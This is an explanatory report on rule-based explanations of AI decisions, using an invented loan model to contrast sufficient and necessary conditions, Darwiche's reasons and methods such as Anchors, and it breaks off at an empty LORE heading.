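# Rule-based explanations of AI decisions: what their conditions mean, why they are not causes, and which users they suit

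## What is a rule-based explanation, and how does it differ from other kinds?

A rule-based explanation accounts for an AI system's decision with an if-then statement of the form "if a case meets these conditions, the system makes this decision." It is one of several formats used in explainable AI (XAI). It dates back to the 1970s and is still common. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), a study of how well people understand different formats, lists rules and numerical weights among the most popular formats for lay users.

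The "if" part of a rule is usually a list of conditions joined by "and". Each condition concerns one feature of the case, which is any piece of information that the system takes in, such as a person's age or a word in a text. Logicians call the two parts of a rule the antecedent and the consequent, and some computer scientists call them the premise and the consequence. This report uses "conditions" and "conclusion". In *PREF-XAI* (Greco, Karolczak and colleagues, 2026), each condition places a feature in a category or an interval, and a rule "covers" a case when the case meets all of its conditions.

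These rules can be very short. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives a rule with one condition for a model that predicts which loans on the Lending Club website will go bad: if the credit score is 649 or less, the model predicts a bad loan. It also gives a rule with two conditions for a model that classifies film reviews by tone: if the words "not" and "bad" both occur, the model classifies the review as positive.

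### A loan model and three applicants

Real credit models are too big to check by eye, so this example uses an invented one. It approves a loan if the applicant has an income of at least £30,000 and no past default, or has a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not). It refuses everyone else. Three people apply.

| Applicant | Income at least £30,000 | Past default | Guarantor | Decision |
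|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | no | no | approved |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | approved |
| Carla | no | no | no | refused |

A rule for Anna would be "income is at least £30,000 and there is no past default, so the model approves". The same rule covers Ben, but so does "there is a guarantor, so the model approves", and the if-then format doesn't determine which of the two Ben should get. This matters little with three features, but Greco and colleagues point out that the number of valid rules for one case often grows exponentially, especially with many features or strongly correlated ones. They add that a single rule with few conditions therefore gives only partial insight into the decision.

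Precision and coverage help in choosing between rules. Precision is the share of cases meeting a rule's conditions that get the decision in its conclusion, and coverage is the share of all cases that meet the conditions. Suppose 100 people apply to the lender, and sixty have an income of at least £30,000. Fifty of those sixty have no past default, and two of the other ten have a guarantor. The short rule "income is at least £30,000, so the model approves" then has a coverage of 60%. Its precision is 52 in 60, or about 87%, because the model refuses the eight defaulters without a guarantor. Adding "no past default" raises precision to 100% and cuts coverage to 50%. Adding conditions usually raises precision and lowers coverage in this way.

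The numbers depend on which cases go into the count. If neither of those two defaulters had found a guarantor, the short rule's precision would drop to 50 in 60, about 83%, with no change at all in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues do not count real applicants directly. They generate altered copies of the case, drawn from some distribution $D$, and define the precision of a rule $A$ as

$$\text{prec}(A) = E_{D(z|A)}\left[1_{f(x)=f(z)}\right],$$

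which is the share of copies $z$ meeting the rule for which the model $f$ gives the same output as for the original case $x$. Coverage is the share of all copies that meet the rule. They set the bar for precision at 95%, so a rule of theirs can have exceptions.

Anna's rule is a local explanation, meaning it explains one decision. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, and for this lender it would be the full formula, including the guarantor. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for designing explanations for non-technical users, classes rule-based explanations as global, while Greco and colleagues allow both kinds and work on local ones. The two are easy to confuse, since even a rule produced for Anna alone applies to everyone who meets its conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues regard this as the format's main advantage, because a reader can tell exactly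 which other cases the rule covers.

### Rules inside the model and rules fitted to it

The invented lender's model consists of rules, so it can be explained by printing the relevant part. Some real models are like this. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) includes decision trees, ordered lists of if-else rules, small rule sets and many clinical scoring systems in this group. Even in a model made of rules, a single rule may not account for a decision. RuleFit, for instance, grows many small decision trees, turns each path through a tree into a rule, and then fits a weight to every rule. The prediction is a weighted sum. A single patient can trigger several rules, some raising the prediction and others lowering it, which makes the result harder to trace than a path through one tree.

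The first explanation programs also worked on rule-based systems, the expert systems of the 1970s, which stored specialists' knowledge as hand-written if-then statements. MYCIN, built at Stanford to advise physicians on infections, had a rule that a round, gram-negative organism is probably *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8. When the program asked for a piece of information, the physician could type WHY and get an English version of the rule that needed it. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter revised from a 1977 paper on MYCIN, that printing a rule can be enough to explain an action if the rule adequately shows the reason for it. Physicians strongly wanted explanations. The literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) cites a ranking of fifteen abilities desired in diagnostic systems, in which explaining decisions to physicians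 came first and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth.

Expert systems declined all the same, and research on explanation declined with them from the early 1990s to the early 2010s. It revived with machine learning, partly because developers often did not understand their own systems and partly for legal reasons. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) cite the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, which demands meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. They choose rules because they consider logic the closest thing to the language of reasoning. A neural network, however, contains no rules to print, so somebody has to fit them afterwards.

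The common way to do that is with a surrogate, a simple model such as a decision tree or rule set, trained on the complex model's outputs for many cases. The explanation comes from the surrogate, so it holds for the original only where the surrogate imitates it accurately. Suppose the lender keeps its formula secret and hardly any applicant has a guarantor. A small surrogate tree could ignore guarantors and still agree with the model almost every time. Its rule for Carla would be "income is below £30,000, so the model refuses", which is false for a low earner with a guarantor. Ribeiro and colleagues object to global surrogates because users cannot tell where the simple model is faithful. Their own method and LORE, by Guidotti and colleagues, examine only cases similar to the one being explained, in the hope that the model behaves more simply there.

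Random forests fall in between. A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, so it already contains thousands of rules, one for each path from the top of a tree to an endpoint. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) describes methods that select a small representative set of these paths, and others that learn new rules from the forest's predictions. A selected path is part of the model, but it gives only one tree's prediction, which the other trees may outvote.

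### "Why this" and "why this and not that"

Anna's rule is an answer to the question "why this decision?". According to *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), people who ask this usually mean "why this and not that?". The decision that occurred is the fact, and the alternative they have in mind is the foil. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, also reports that people ask why P happened instead of Q, and that they expect one or two selected causes in reply, hardly ever a complete list.

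A contrastive rule has two halves, one for the decision the system made and one for a different decision. The example in van der Waa and colleagues comes from a system that advises diabetes patients on insulin. The system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. The example leaves out 10 to 30 degrees, although the format is supposed to make the boundary between two decisions explicit. Guidotti and colleagues describe a 22-year-old with no job and no car who is refused a loan of 10,000. The plain rule attributes the refusal to being 25 or younger, having no job and asking for more than 5,000. They also give counterfactual rules, one of which is that the applicant would have been approved with a job as a clerk and a car.

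The answer depends on the foil. If Carla asks why the model refused her but approved Anna, the answer is her income, because that is the only difference between them. She differs from Ben in two ways, and matching him on either one would have been enough to get her the loan.

### One refusal in four forms

Rules compete with three other formats, and Carla's refusal can be put in each of them.

An example of a rule-based explanation is "Income is below £30,000 and there is no guarantor, so the model refuses." This is true of everybody who meets both conditions, but it leaves out what happens to people who do not. Ribeiro and colleagues note the same limit in their film-review example, where the reader does not know what the model will do if "not" or "bad" is missing. *Rules or Weights?* states that rules give explicit thresholds at which the result will change. That is true of a complete decision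 tree, which is what the study shows its users, but not always of a single rule. Ben, for example, has a guarantor, so the model would still approve him if his income fell below £30,000, or even to nothing.

Feature attribution gives each input feature a weight for its contribution to the output: "The missing guarantor counted −0.42, the low income −0.29 and the clean record +0.08." These weights are Shapley values, a method of dividing credit from game theory, which the popular method SHAP approximates. To calculate them, we treat the three facts about an applicant as independent coin tosses. The model approves five of the eight equally likely combinations, so the chance of approval starts at 0.625. We then reveal Carla's facts one by one, note how far each moves the chance, and average each fact's effect over the six possible orders. Together, the three weights bring 0.625 down to zero.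 They don't include the £30,000 threshold or show that fixing either of the two negative items would have been enough for approval. *Rules or Weights?* points out the general problem that weights show which attributes have influence, but not how to change the decision.

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to differ for the model to decide otherwise: "With an income of at least £30,000 and everything else unchanged, Carla would have got the loan." This explanation includes the income threshold but omits that a guarantor would also have got her the loan. It is also no guide to other people's refusals, because a higher income alone would not get a loan for a low earner with a past default.

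An example-based explanation shows similar cases and their outcomes: "An earlier applicant with a similar income, no default and no guarantor was also refused, while Anna, who differs from Carla only in her higher income, got the loan." It doesn't state the reason, so the reader has to infer from the cases which difference mattered and where the boundary lies. This is easy when two people differ in one feature out of three, but much harder with thirty features. Jin and colleagues note that similar examples don't highlight the features to compare. The line between example-based and counterfactual explanations is a matter of convention. Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, treats a counterfactual as a kind of example, namely a nearby case that the model decides differently.

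### Sufficient, necessary, cause

It is harder than the format suggests to say what a rule's conditions assert about its conclusion, and terms such as "sufficient" and "necessary" are easy to mix up. Suppose a garden path is wet in the morning. Overnight rain is a sufficient condition for this, because the path gets wet whenever it rains. A necessary condition is one without which the outcome does not occur. Rain is not necessary in general, because a sprinkler can also wet the path. But if it rained on a night when the sprinkler was off, rain was necessary on that night, because the path would have stayed dry without it if everything else had been the same.

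A cause is something whose change would alter the outcome. Suppose your neighbours have no sprinkler, so puddles on their path always mean rain. Those puddles are then a sufficient condition for your path being wet. They are a sign of the rain, but they do not cause your path to be wet, because mopping them up would not dry it.

A user can ask what caused an AI system's output or what caused the event in the world that the output concerns. One of MYCIN's rules was that an infected patient who lives in California's San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal infection. Typing in a different address could change the program's suggestion but not the patient's illness. The address is therefore a cause of the output, but *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* observes that the program contained no information about how living in the valley leads to infection. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*,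 Clancey sorted MYCIN's rules into four groups by what justified them, and only one group rested on a causal argument. The others rested on identifying properties, definitions, or common knowledge, such as "if the patient is male, then the patient is not pregnant".

Writers on AI explanation disagree about whether a rule's conditions are sufficient or necessary for a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues call the conditions of their rules "sufficient", in quotation marks because exceptions are possible. Delaunay writes that rule-based methods find "the necessary conditions" for a prediction, and cites the method of Ribeiro and colleagues as an example.

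## In what sense are the conditions of a rule necessary?

Delaunay's claim that rule-based methods find necessary conditions is probably deliberate. The slides for Delaunay's thesis defence repeat it, this time about both LORE and Anchors, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues.

The example rules in Delaunay's thesis don't fit the claim, though. In one, if a person is under 20 and monitors their calorie consumption, the model predicts no risk of obesity. If being under 20 were necessary for that prediction, the model would have to predict a risk of obesity for everyone aged 20 or over, however they ate, and nobody would read the rule that way. Conditions that make a model predict something are sufficient for the prediction.

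The statement "if A, then Y", written $A \rightarrow Y$, rules out only A without Y, so Y might also occur without A. To call A necessary for Y is to make the reverse statement, $Y \rightarrow A$, which rules out Y without A. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes the two as converses for this reason. The necessary condition in an if-then rule is its conclusion, because if everybody who meets A gets approved, then nobody can meet A without approval.

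The obesity rule isn't strictly sufficient either. For the same 18-year-old, Delaunay lists a counterfactual explanation in which the person sometimes eats between meals and eats high-calorie food. These changes raise the risk score from 30 to 70, past the cut-off of 50. The person is still under 20 and still monitors calories, so the rule must have exceptions.

### Three meanings of "necessary"

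Delaunay's phrase has more charitable readings, because "necessary" has at least three meanings here, and a condition can be necessary in one sense but not in the others.

In the strictest sense, a condition is necessary if no case gets the decision without it. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) uses a small model that contains such a condition. The model has three yes-or-no features worth 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 points, and gives a positive output at 0.5 points or more. No case can reach 0.5 without the first feature, so that feature is necessary. It is not sufficient, because it is worth only 0.4.

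A condition can also be necessary in one particular case with everything else unchanged, like the rain on the night when the sprinkler was off. Anna's income is necessary in this way because she has no guarantor, so with a lower income she would not have got the loan. A high enough income is not necessary in every case, because other people get loans through a guarantor.

In the weakest sense, a condition is necessary to the rule itself if removing it would make the rule cover cases that the model decides differently. Both conditions are necessary in the rule "income is at least £30,000 and there is no past default, so the model approves". Without the income condition, the rule would cover Carla, whom the model refuses. Without the condition on defaults, it would cover high earners with a past default and no guarantor, whom the model also refuses.

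Ben's case shows why it matters which meaning of "necessary" a writer intends. The same rule covers him, and both conditions are still necessary to the rule, but neither is necessary for Ben to get the loan, because his guarantor would get it for him anyway.

A condition that is necessary in every case is necessary in each case that gets the decision, and a condition that is necessary in a case must appear in every exceptionless rule that covers that case. Suppose a rule for Anna left out her income. Someone identical to Anna except for a lower income would still meet the rule, but the model would refuse them, so the rule would have an exception. Neither implication holds in reverse, as Ben's income shows.

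In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie gave conditions of the weakest kind a name, INUS conditions. An INUS condition is an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition, and Mackie argued that what people call a cause is often one of these. His example was a short circuit that starts a house fire. The short circuit was insufficient by itself, since it also needed something flammable nearby. It was a necessary part of a sufficient combination, because the other circumstances would not have burned the house down without it. The combination was unnecessary, because houses also burn down for other reasons.

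Anna's income fits this pattern. It is not sufficient alone, as the refused high earners show, but it is a necessary part of the pair "income and no default". That pair is sufficient for approval but not necessary, because applicants can also be approved with a guarantor. This is probably the best defence of Delaunay's wording, since the conditions of a well-made rule usually are necessary parts of something sufficient. They may still not be causes, because mere signs of an outcome can also fit Mackie's pattern.

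Even this weak necessity depends on the rule having no redundant conditions. "Income is at least £30,000, there is no past default and the applicant owns a car, so the model approves" is true of the lender, but it would still be true without the car condition. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, regard the output of Anchors as an approximation to a smallest sufficient set of facts. An "optimistic" approximation lacks some of the facts it needs, and a "pessimistic" one contains facts it doesn't need. A user who sees only the rule can't tell whether it has either fault.

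### Working out the reasons for one decision

To find out what is necessary in a case, it helps to have every sufficient set of facts and not just the one that a rule happens to state. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, give a procedure for this, building on the earlier work by Darwiche and Hirth. It needs the model's decisions as a logical formula. Let $I$ stand for an income of at least £30,000, $N$ for no past default and $G$ for a guarantor. The lender approves whenever

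$$(I \wedge N) \vee G$$

is true, where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or".

Some combinations of facts in a case guarantee the decision whatever the other features are. Logicians call such a combination an implicant, and a prime implicant if no fact can be dropped without losing the guarantee. The prime implicants are the sufficient reasons for the decision. Anna has one, {income, no default}. Ben has two, {income, no default} and {guarantor}. Carla's refusal has one, {low income, no guarantor}, which does not include her clean record.

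Joining the sufficient reasons with "or" gives the complete reason, which covers every way in which the facts of this case can bring about the decision. It may use only facts that are true of the case. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) explains that without this restriction, the model's whole formula would count as the reason, and every approved applicant would get the same answer. For Ben, the complete reason is the same as the whole formula, because he meets every condition the lender looks for. For Anna, it is only $I \wedge N$, since she has no guarantor.

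Finally, rewrite the complete reason as a list of "or" statements that must all hold. For Ben this gives

$$(I \wedge N) \vee G = (I \vee G) \wedge (N \vee G).$$

Each bracket on the right is a prime implicate, a statement that follows from the complete reason but no longer follows if any of its alternatives is removed. Darwiche and Ji call these the necessary reasons. The first one means that Ben must keep his income or his guarantor. Losing both would change the decision to a refusal, but losing only one would not.

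| Applicant | Sufficient reasons | Necessary reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anna (approved) | {income, no default} | {income}; {no default} |
| Ben (approved) | {income, no default}; {guarantor} | {income, guarantor}; {no default, guarantor} |
| Carla (refused) | {low income, no guarantor} | {low income}; {no guarantor} |

Each column lists sets of facts. Keeping every fact in a sufficient reason preserves the decision, while changing every fact in a necessary reason alters it, provided the features are yes-or-no. Anna and Carla each have only one sufficient reason, so every fact in it is necessary on its own. No single fact is necessary for Ben, but he still has necessary reasons, each containing at least two facts.

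The terminology changed between the two papers. Darwiche and Hirth use "necessary reason" only for a decision's sole sufficient reason. By this definition, Anna's {income, no default} is the necessary reason for her approval, and Ben has no necessary reason.

The proviso "with everything else unchanged" also matters more than it may seem. Darwiche and Hirth give the formula

$$(X \wedge Y \wedge Z) \vee (\neg X \wedge \neg Y \wedge Z),$$

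where $\neg$ means "not", and a case in which $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are all true. As an illustration, imagine a fraud filter that passes a payment if the signature is valid ($Z$) and the billing and delivery addresses are either both domestic or both foreign. For a domestic payment, all three facts are necessary. A foreign billing address alone would get the payment blocked, and so would a foreign delivery address alone. Change both together, and the payment passes again. It does so for a new reason, because the facts that justified the first decision are gone.

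### How sufficient and necessary reasons determine each other

Each of Ben's necessary reasons takes one fact from each of his sufficient reasons, {income, no default} and {guarantor}. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that the two kinds of reason are always related in this way. It calls sufficient reasons "abductive explanations" and necessary reasons "contrastive explanations", and shows that each kind consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any of its members would stop it from being a hitting set.

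A decision is guaranteed as long as one sufficient reason remains intact, so changing the decision requires changing at least one fact in every sufficient reason. After those changes, the remaining facts no longer guarantee the decision, so some setting of the changed features must produce a different one. Conversely, a set of facts that guarantees the decision must contain at least one fact from every necessary reason. If it contained none from one of them, a person could change all the facts in that necessary reason and get a different decision without changing anything in the set.

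The result is older than research on explaining machine learning. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) presents it as a consequence of earlier work on model-based diagnosis, where engineers look for the components whose failure would explain a fault. Ignatiev and colleagues credit Reiter's work from the 1980s.

The theorem can also catch mistakes, including one in the paper that proved it. Ignatiev and colleagues use a small textbook decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. The tree predicts "skip" for long texts. For short texts, it predicts "read" if the thread is new, and otherwise only if the user knows the author. For a short text in a new thread by a known author, they give {short, new thread} as the only sufficient reason, but {short, known author} is also sufficient. If {short, new thread} were the only one, {new thread} would be a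 necessary reason, so moving the text to an old thread would change the prediction. It doesn't, because the user knows the author. The second sufficient reason is easy to overlook because no single path through the tree consists of just those two facts. The necessary reasons are {short} and {new thread, known author}.

The sufficient reasons for a decision can be worked out from the necessary reasons, and vice versa, but one list can be much longer than the other. The number of sufficient reasons can be exponential, but Darwiche and Ji prove that for a decision tree, the number of necessary reasons is at most the number of endpoints with a different decision. This makes sense because changing the decision means reaching one of those endpoints, and for each endpoint, one set of facts keeps the case from reaching it.

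### Why a rule leaves necessary conditions out

A rule normally states one sufficient reason. By the duality, it must contain at least one fact from every necessary reason, but it can leave out the others. For example, "There is a guarantor, so the model approves" is a good rule for Ben, even though it leaves out income and defaults, which each belong to one of his necessary reasons.

Darwiche and Ji give a longer example, in which a college admissions model rejects an applicant who scored below 1450 on the SAT (a US admissions test), had a medium grade average, and failed both the essay and the interview. There are two sufficient reasons for the rejection: {essay failed, interview failed} and {SAT below 1450, medium grades, interview failed}. A rule built from the first would be short and have no exceptions, but it would leave out test scores and grades. The necessary reasons are {interview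 failed}, {SAT below 1450, essay failed} and {medium grades, essay failed}. The model would have admitted the applicant if they had passed the interview. If they had passed only the essay, it would still have rejected them because of the second sufficient reason, which the short rule doesn't include.

The rule also doesn't reveal which of its own conditions is necessary in the case. The failed interview is, and the failed essay isn't, but both appear in the rule in the same way. This can hide something important. Darwiche and Ji describe Luna, whom another admissions model accepts. She passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, has applied before and comes from a rich hometown. There are four sufficient reasons for accepting her:

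- exam, good grades and rich hometown
- exam, work experience and rich hometown
- exam, previous application and rich hometown
- good grades, work experience and rich hometown

Any one of them would make an acceptable-looking rule, with the hometown as one of three conditions. Only the full list shows that the hometown is in all of them, and therefore that Luna would have been rejected without it. This is why Darwiche and Ji call the decision biased.

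The rules so far have had no exceptions. If a method allows exceptions, its rules can omit even a condition that is necessary by itself. "Income is at least £30,000, so the model approves" covers Anna with fairly high precision, but it omits her clean record, without which she would have been refused. Conditions that nearly everybody meets are the most likely to be omitted. If the lender also refused anyone under 18, being an adult would be necessary for every approval. But if all the applicants that a method examines are adults, adding "is at least 18" can't improve the rule's precision, so there is no reason to include it.

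In the definitions above, a reason is "smallest" if nothing can be dropped from it, so the rejected applicant has one sufficient reason with two facts and another with three. A stricter definition keeps only the sets with the fewest facts. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) develops a logical framework for questions of the form "Why P but not Q?" that includes a version of contrastive explanations based on counting. For yes-or-no features, Darwiche and Ji show that the shortest necessary reasons match the counterfactual explanations that change the fewest features. Anyone who sees only the shortest necessary reasons will miss the longer ones, which may be easier to act on.

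### Features with more than two values

A yes-or-no feature can change in only one way. Real features often have more than two values, and in that case a necessary reason identifies what to change but not what to change it to. In the admissions example, the applicant would have got in with a pass in the essay and high grades, but not with a pass in the essay and low grades, even though both cases change both facts in {medium grades, essay failed}.

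Darwiche illustrates this problem with a patient, Lara, who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. A model classifies her as having a certain disease. One necessary reason for this decision is {diabetes}, and the other is {overweight, blood type A}. There are six ways to change both facts in the second reason, since her weight can become normal or low and her blood type can become B, AB or O. Only three of these combinations change the decision. For example, low weight with type O changes it, but low weight with type AB does not. The theory guarantees only that at least one combination does.

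The remedy is to allow broader conditions, such as "blood type A or B" in place of "blood type A". Darwiche calls the results general reasons. One of Lara's general necessary reasons is that she is overweight or has blood type A, B or AB. To violate it, she would need to have type O blood and be normal weight or underweight, and either combination would change the decision. Every violation of a general necessary reason changes the decision. Broader conditions also make better rules. Another model in the tutorial gives a positive decision for a 42-year-old patient with a body mass index of 28. The narrow version of the reason is that the patient is at least 40 with an index from 27 up to 30, which merely repeats the patient's age and weight bands. The general version is that the patient is either at least 18 with an index of at least 27, or at least 40 with an index of at least 25.

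Most printed rules use thresholds and so resemble the general version, but much of the theory uses narrow conditions. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023), which studies general reasons in detail, notes that narrow conditions are prevalent in the literature even where features have many values.

A similar problem arises when there are more than two possible decisions. Suppose a model can grant a large loan, grant a small loan or refuse, and it grants somebody a small one. Changing the facts in a necessary reason for the small loan can change the decision, but the new decision might be a refusal. Darwiche therefore treats "small loan" and "refusal" as a single outcome, "no large loan", and looks for the necessary reasons for that. The right changes to the facts in those reasons then lead to the large loan.

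### Necessity by degree

Few conditions in a real model are strictly necessary or strictly sufficient, so several researchers measure how close they come. The simplest measures are proportions of cases. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* suggests measuring how sufficient a condition $x$ is for an outcome $y$ by $P(y|x)$, the precision of the rule "if $x$, then $y$", and how necessary it is by $P(x|y)$, the share of cases with the outcome that meet the condition. This second measure is known as recall, and explanations that include precision often leave out recall.

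Suppose 1,000 people apply to the lender. Five hundred have an income of at least £30,000, and the model approves 450 of them. It also approves 100 of the others, all through a guarantor. The rule "income is at least £30,000, so the model approves" has a precision of 450 in 500, so the income condition is 90% sufficient for approval. Of the 550 approved applicants, 450 meet the condition, so it is only about 82% necessary.

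These two numbers can change independently. If 450 low earners had a guarantor, rather than 100, the rule's precision would still be 90%, but half of all approvals would lack the condition. A user who sees only the precision cannot tell which of the two lenders they are dealing with.

Necessity can also be measured as the share of people without the condition who miss out on the outcome. "Everyone approved has the income" and "everyone without the income is refused" are logically equivalent, but the corresponding shares can differ. The model refuses 400 of the 500 low earners, so the income is 80% necessary by this measure. If another 4,000 low earners without a guarantor apply and are all refused, the measure rises to 4,400 in 4,500, or 98%, while the share of approved applicants who have the income stays at 82%. The 98% mostly reflects how many applications the lender gets from people with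 no chance of approval. The 82% is the better guide to whether people can get a loan without this income.

None of these shares shows how often the income was necessary in the individual case. For that, somebody has to change it and see what the model does. Mothilal and Tan define two measures along these lines, called $\alpha$ for necessity and $\beta$ for sufficiency. In the simplest version of $\alpha$, they take cases that have both the condition and the outcome, change only the feature in question, and count how often the outcome changes. For $\beta$, they set the feature to a given value and count how often the outcome follows:

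$$\beta = \Pr(y = y^* \mid x_j \leftarrow a).$$

The arrow means that somebody sets feature $x_j$ to the value $a$, whether or not the case already had that value. This makes $\beta$ different from precision, which is calculated only from cases that already meet the condition.

We need two more facts to calculate both for the lender. Suppose 150 of the 450 approved high earners also have a guarantor. They would have got the loan on any income, so the income was necessary for the other 300. Suppose also that 160 of the 400 refused low earners have no past default. A higher income would help only these 160.

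| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many people with the income does the model approve? (precision) | 450 of 500 | 90% |
| How many approved people have the income? | 450 of 550 | 82% |
| How many people without the income does the model refuse? | 400 of 500 | 80% |
| How many approved people with the income would lose the loan without it? ($\alpha$) | 300 of 450 | 67% |
| How many applicants would the model approve if all had the income? ($\beta$) | 710 of 1,000 | 71% |

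All five are reasonable measures of how necessary or sufficient the income is, and they range from 67% to 90%. Precision and $\beta$ differ because low earners in this example are more likely to have a past default, which raising their incomes would not erase.

Mothilal and Tan used the idea to test feature attributions. They took the top three features according to SHAP and LIME, another popular method that fits a simple weighted model around one case. They then ran counterfactual search algorithms on 200 random cases from each of three datasets about income or credit. To test whether a top feature was necessary, they let the algorithms change only that feature. To test whether it was sufficient, they let the algorithms change everything else. In the German-Credit dataset, which has 20 features, none of the top features scored above 50% for necessity, and many scored below 30%. Sufficiency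 was close to zero there and in one of the other datasets. They conclude that highly ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient.

This is a fair warning against reading "important" as "necessary", but the test is harsh. In the paper's German-Credit results, the features outside the top three scored almost 100% for necessity. That is less surprising than it sounds, because the test compares 17 features that can change together with a single one. The sufficiency test is harsher still, because the algorithm searches for exceptions instead of sampling cases at random. The lender's short income rule has a precision of 90%, but it would probably do badly on this test too, because a search that can add a past default to Anna's file will soon find a version that the model refuses.

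*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) treats sufficiency and necessity as two ends of a scale. A set of features is sufficient, within some margin, if the model's output stays close to the original when those features keep their values and the others vary at random. The set is necessary if the output falls back to the model's overall average when those features vary and the others keep their values. The method looks for a small set with a low weighted sum of two errors, which are the output's distance from the original in the first case and from the average in the second.

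Ben's approval illustrates this. If each fact that varies is again an independent coin toss, the model's average output is 0.625 when all the facts vary. His guarantor is perfectly sufficient, since keeping it fixes the output at 1, but it is far from necessary, since the output also stays at 1 when only the guarantor varies. The pair {income, guarantor} is just as sufficient and much closer to necessary, because the output drops to 0.75 when both vary. The slightly larger set gives a fuller account of why Ben got the loan.

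The relative weight given to necessity and sufficiency affects which features count as most important. In an experiment with ten features of Californian residents and a model that predicts whether they earn over $50,000, the researchers looked for the best set of at most three features. The set changed steadily as they shifted the weight from necessity to sufficiency.

The difference is visible in brain scans on which the researchers marked the parts that were sufficient and the parts that were necessary for a network to detect a haemorrhage. In the scans they show, the sufficient parts cover one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, because one clear haemorrhage is enough for a positive result. The necessary parts include at least some of every haemorrhage, because if one were left intact, it could keep the result positive. A doctor who saw only the sufficient part could easily think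 it showed all the bleeding. In one scan, it covers only haemorrhages in the left frontal lobe, although the patient has them on both sides.

However, "necessary" has a weaker meaning here than in Anna's case. When the researchers masked all the necessary regions of that scan, the network's output fell to about 0.64, its output for an average image. With a cut-off of 0.5, the network would still have reported a haemorrhage.

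## How are the conditions found, and what does each method guarantee?

The lender's formula fits on one line, so anyone can work out its sufficient reasons by hand. Most real models are too big for that, or their owners keep them secret, so someone has to search for conditions that guarantee the decision. The four main ways of getting a rule differ most in what a user may conclude from it.

| Method | Where the rule comes from | What holds for certain | Check of necessity |
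|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | It adds conditions and tests them on altered copies of the case | Nothing, but precision on such copies is very probably high | None |
| LORE | It fits a small decision tree to invented neighbours of the case | The rule is true of the tree, though not always of the model | Partial, through counterfactual rules that are true of the tree |
| Exact methods | They remove conditions while a solver proves that the rest fix the decision | The rule has no exceptions among the cases in the proof | Every condition is necessary to the rule |
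| Rule models | They print the part of the model that made the decision | The rule belongs to the model | None |

### Anchors

Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, starts from an empty rule that covers every case. In each round, it makes candidate rules by adding one condition that is true of the case being explained, estimates their precision on altered copies of that case, and keeps the best. For Anna, the first round might pick her income. That rule's precision is 87%, below the required 95%, so the second round adds "no past default" and the search can stop.

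Calculating a rule's precision exactly would usually take far too many copies, so the method works with estimates. It requires of a rule $A$ that

$$P(\text{prec}(A) \geq \tau) \geq 1 - \delta,$$

where $\tau$ is the bar and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. With the paper's settings of 0.95 and 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of the copies meeting the rule get the original decision. Among the rules that pass, the method looks for the one with the greatest coverage.

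To save queries, the algorithm concentrates on the candidate with the best average so far and the rival that could still turn out to be better. It keeps drawing copies for both until it can tell which is better, to within a set margin. The explanations in the paper took from a few seconds to a few minutes. To shorten the search, *MAnchors* (2025) reuses and adapts earlier rules instead of starting from nothing each time.

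A search that keeps only one candidate per round can miss a rule that covers more people. In Ben's case, it would stop in the first round at "there is a guarantor", because that condition is perfectly precise on its own. If few applicants have a guarantor, this rule covers few people, while "income is at least £30,000 and there is no past default" covers half of all applicants. The full method therefore carries ten candidates from round to round and returns the passing rule that covers the most applicants.

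The software doesn't always follow the paper here. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default code for text looks for the shortest rule, because shorter rules tend to have larger coverage. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of Anchors, also looked for the shortest rule, using length as a measure of the reader's effort. For Ben, the shortest rule has the smaller coverage, so aiming for the shortest rule and aiming for the largest coverage lead to different rules. *A Sea of Words* (2022) found that the default code can even name a word that the model doesn't use.

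The guarantee allows for some failures. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* reports a test of Anchors on 100 cases from the German credit data, with a 90% threshold and a 10% risk of error. The rules from Anchors fell below the threshold in 14 cases, only slightly more than the ten these settings allow.

A more basic problem is that the user doesn't know where a rule's exceptions are. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that anchors with a precision below 100% are "fully uninformative" if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. They become informative if precision is perfect or the tree's depth is limited. The likely reason is that a deep enough tree can have exceptions anywhere in the region the rule covers, so a rule with 95% precision doesn't establish what the model will decide in any particular case. This is a worst-case result, and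 a user with reason to think the model behaves simply near the case can still learn something from the rule.

Anchors has no measure of necessity. Because it only ever adds conditions, one that it picked early can also become redundant later.

### LORE

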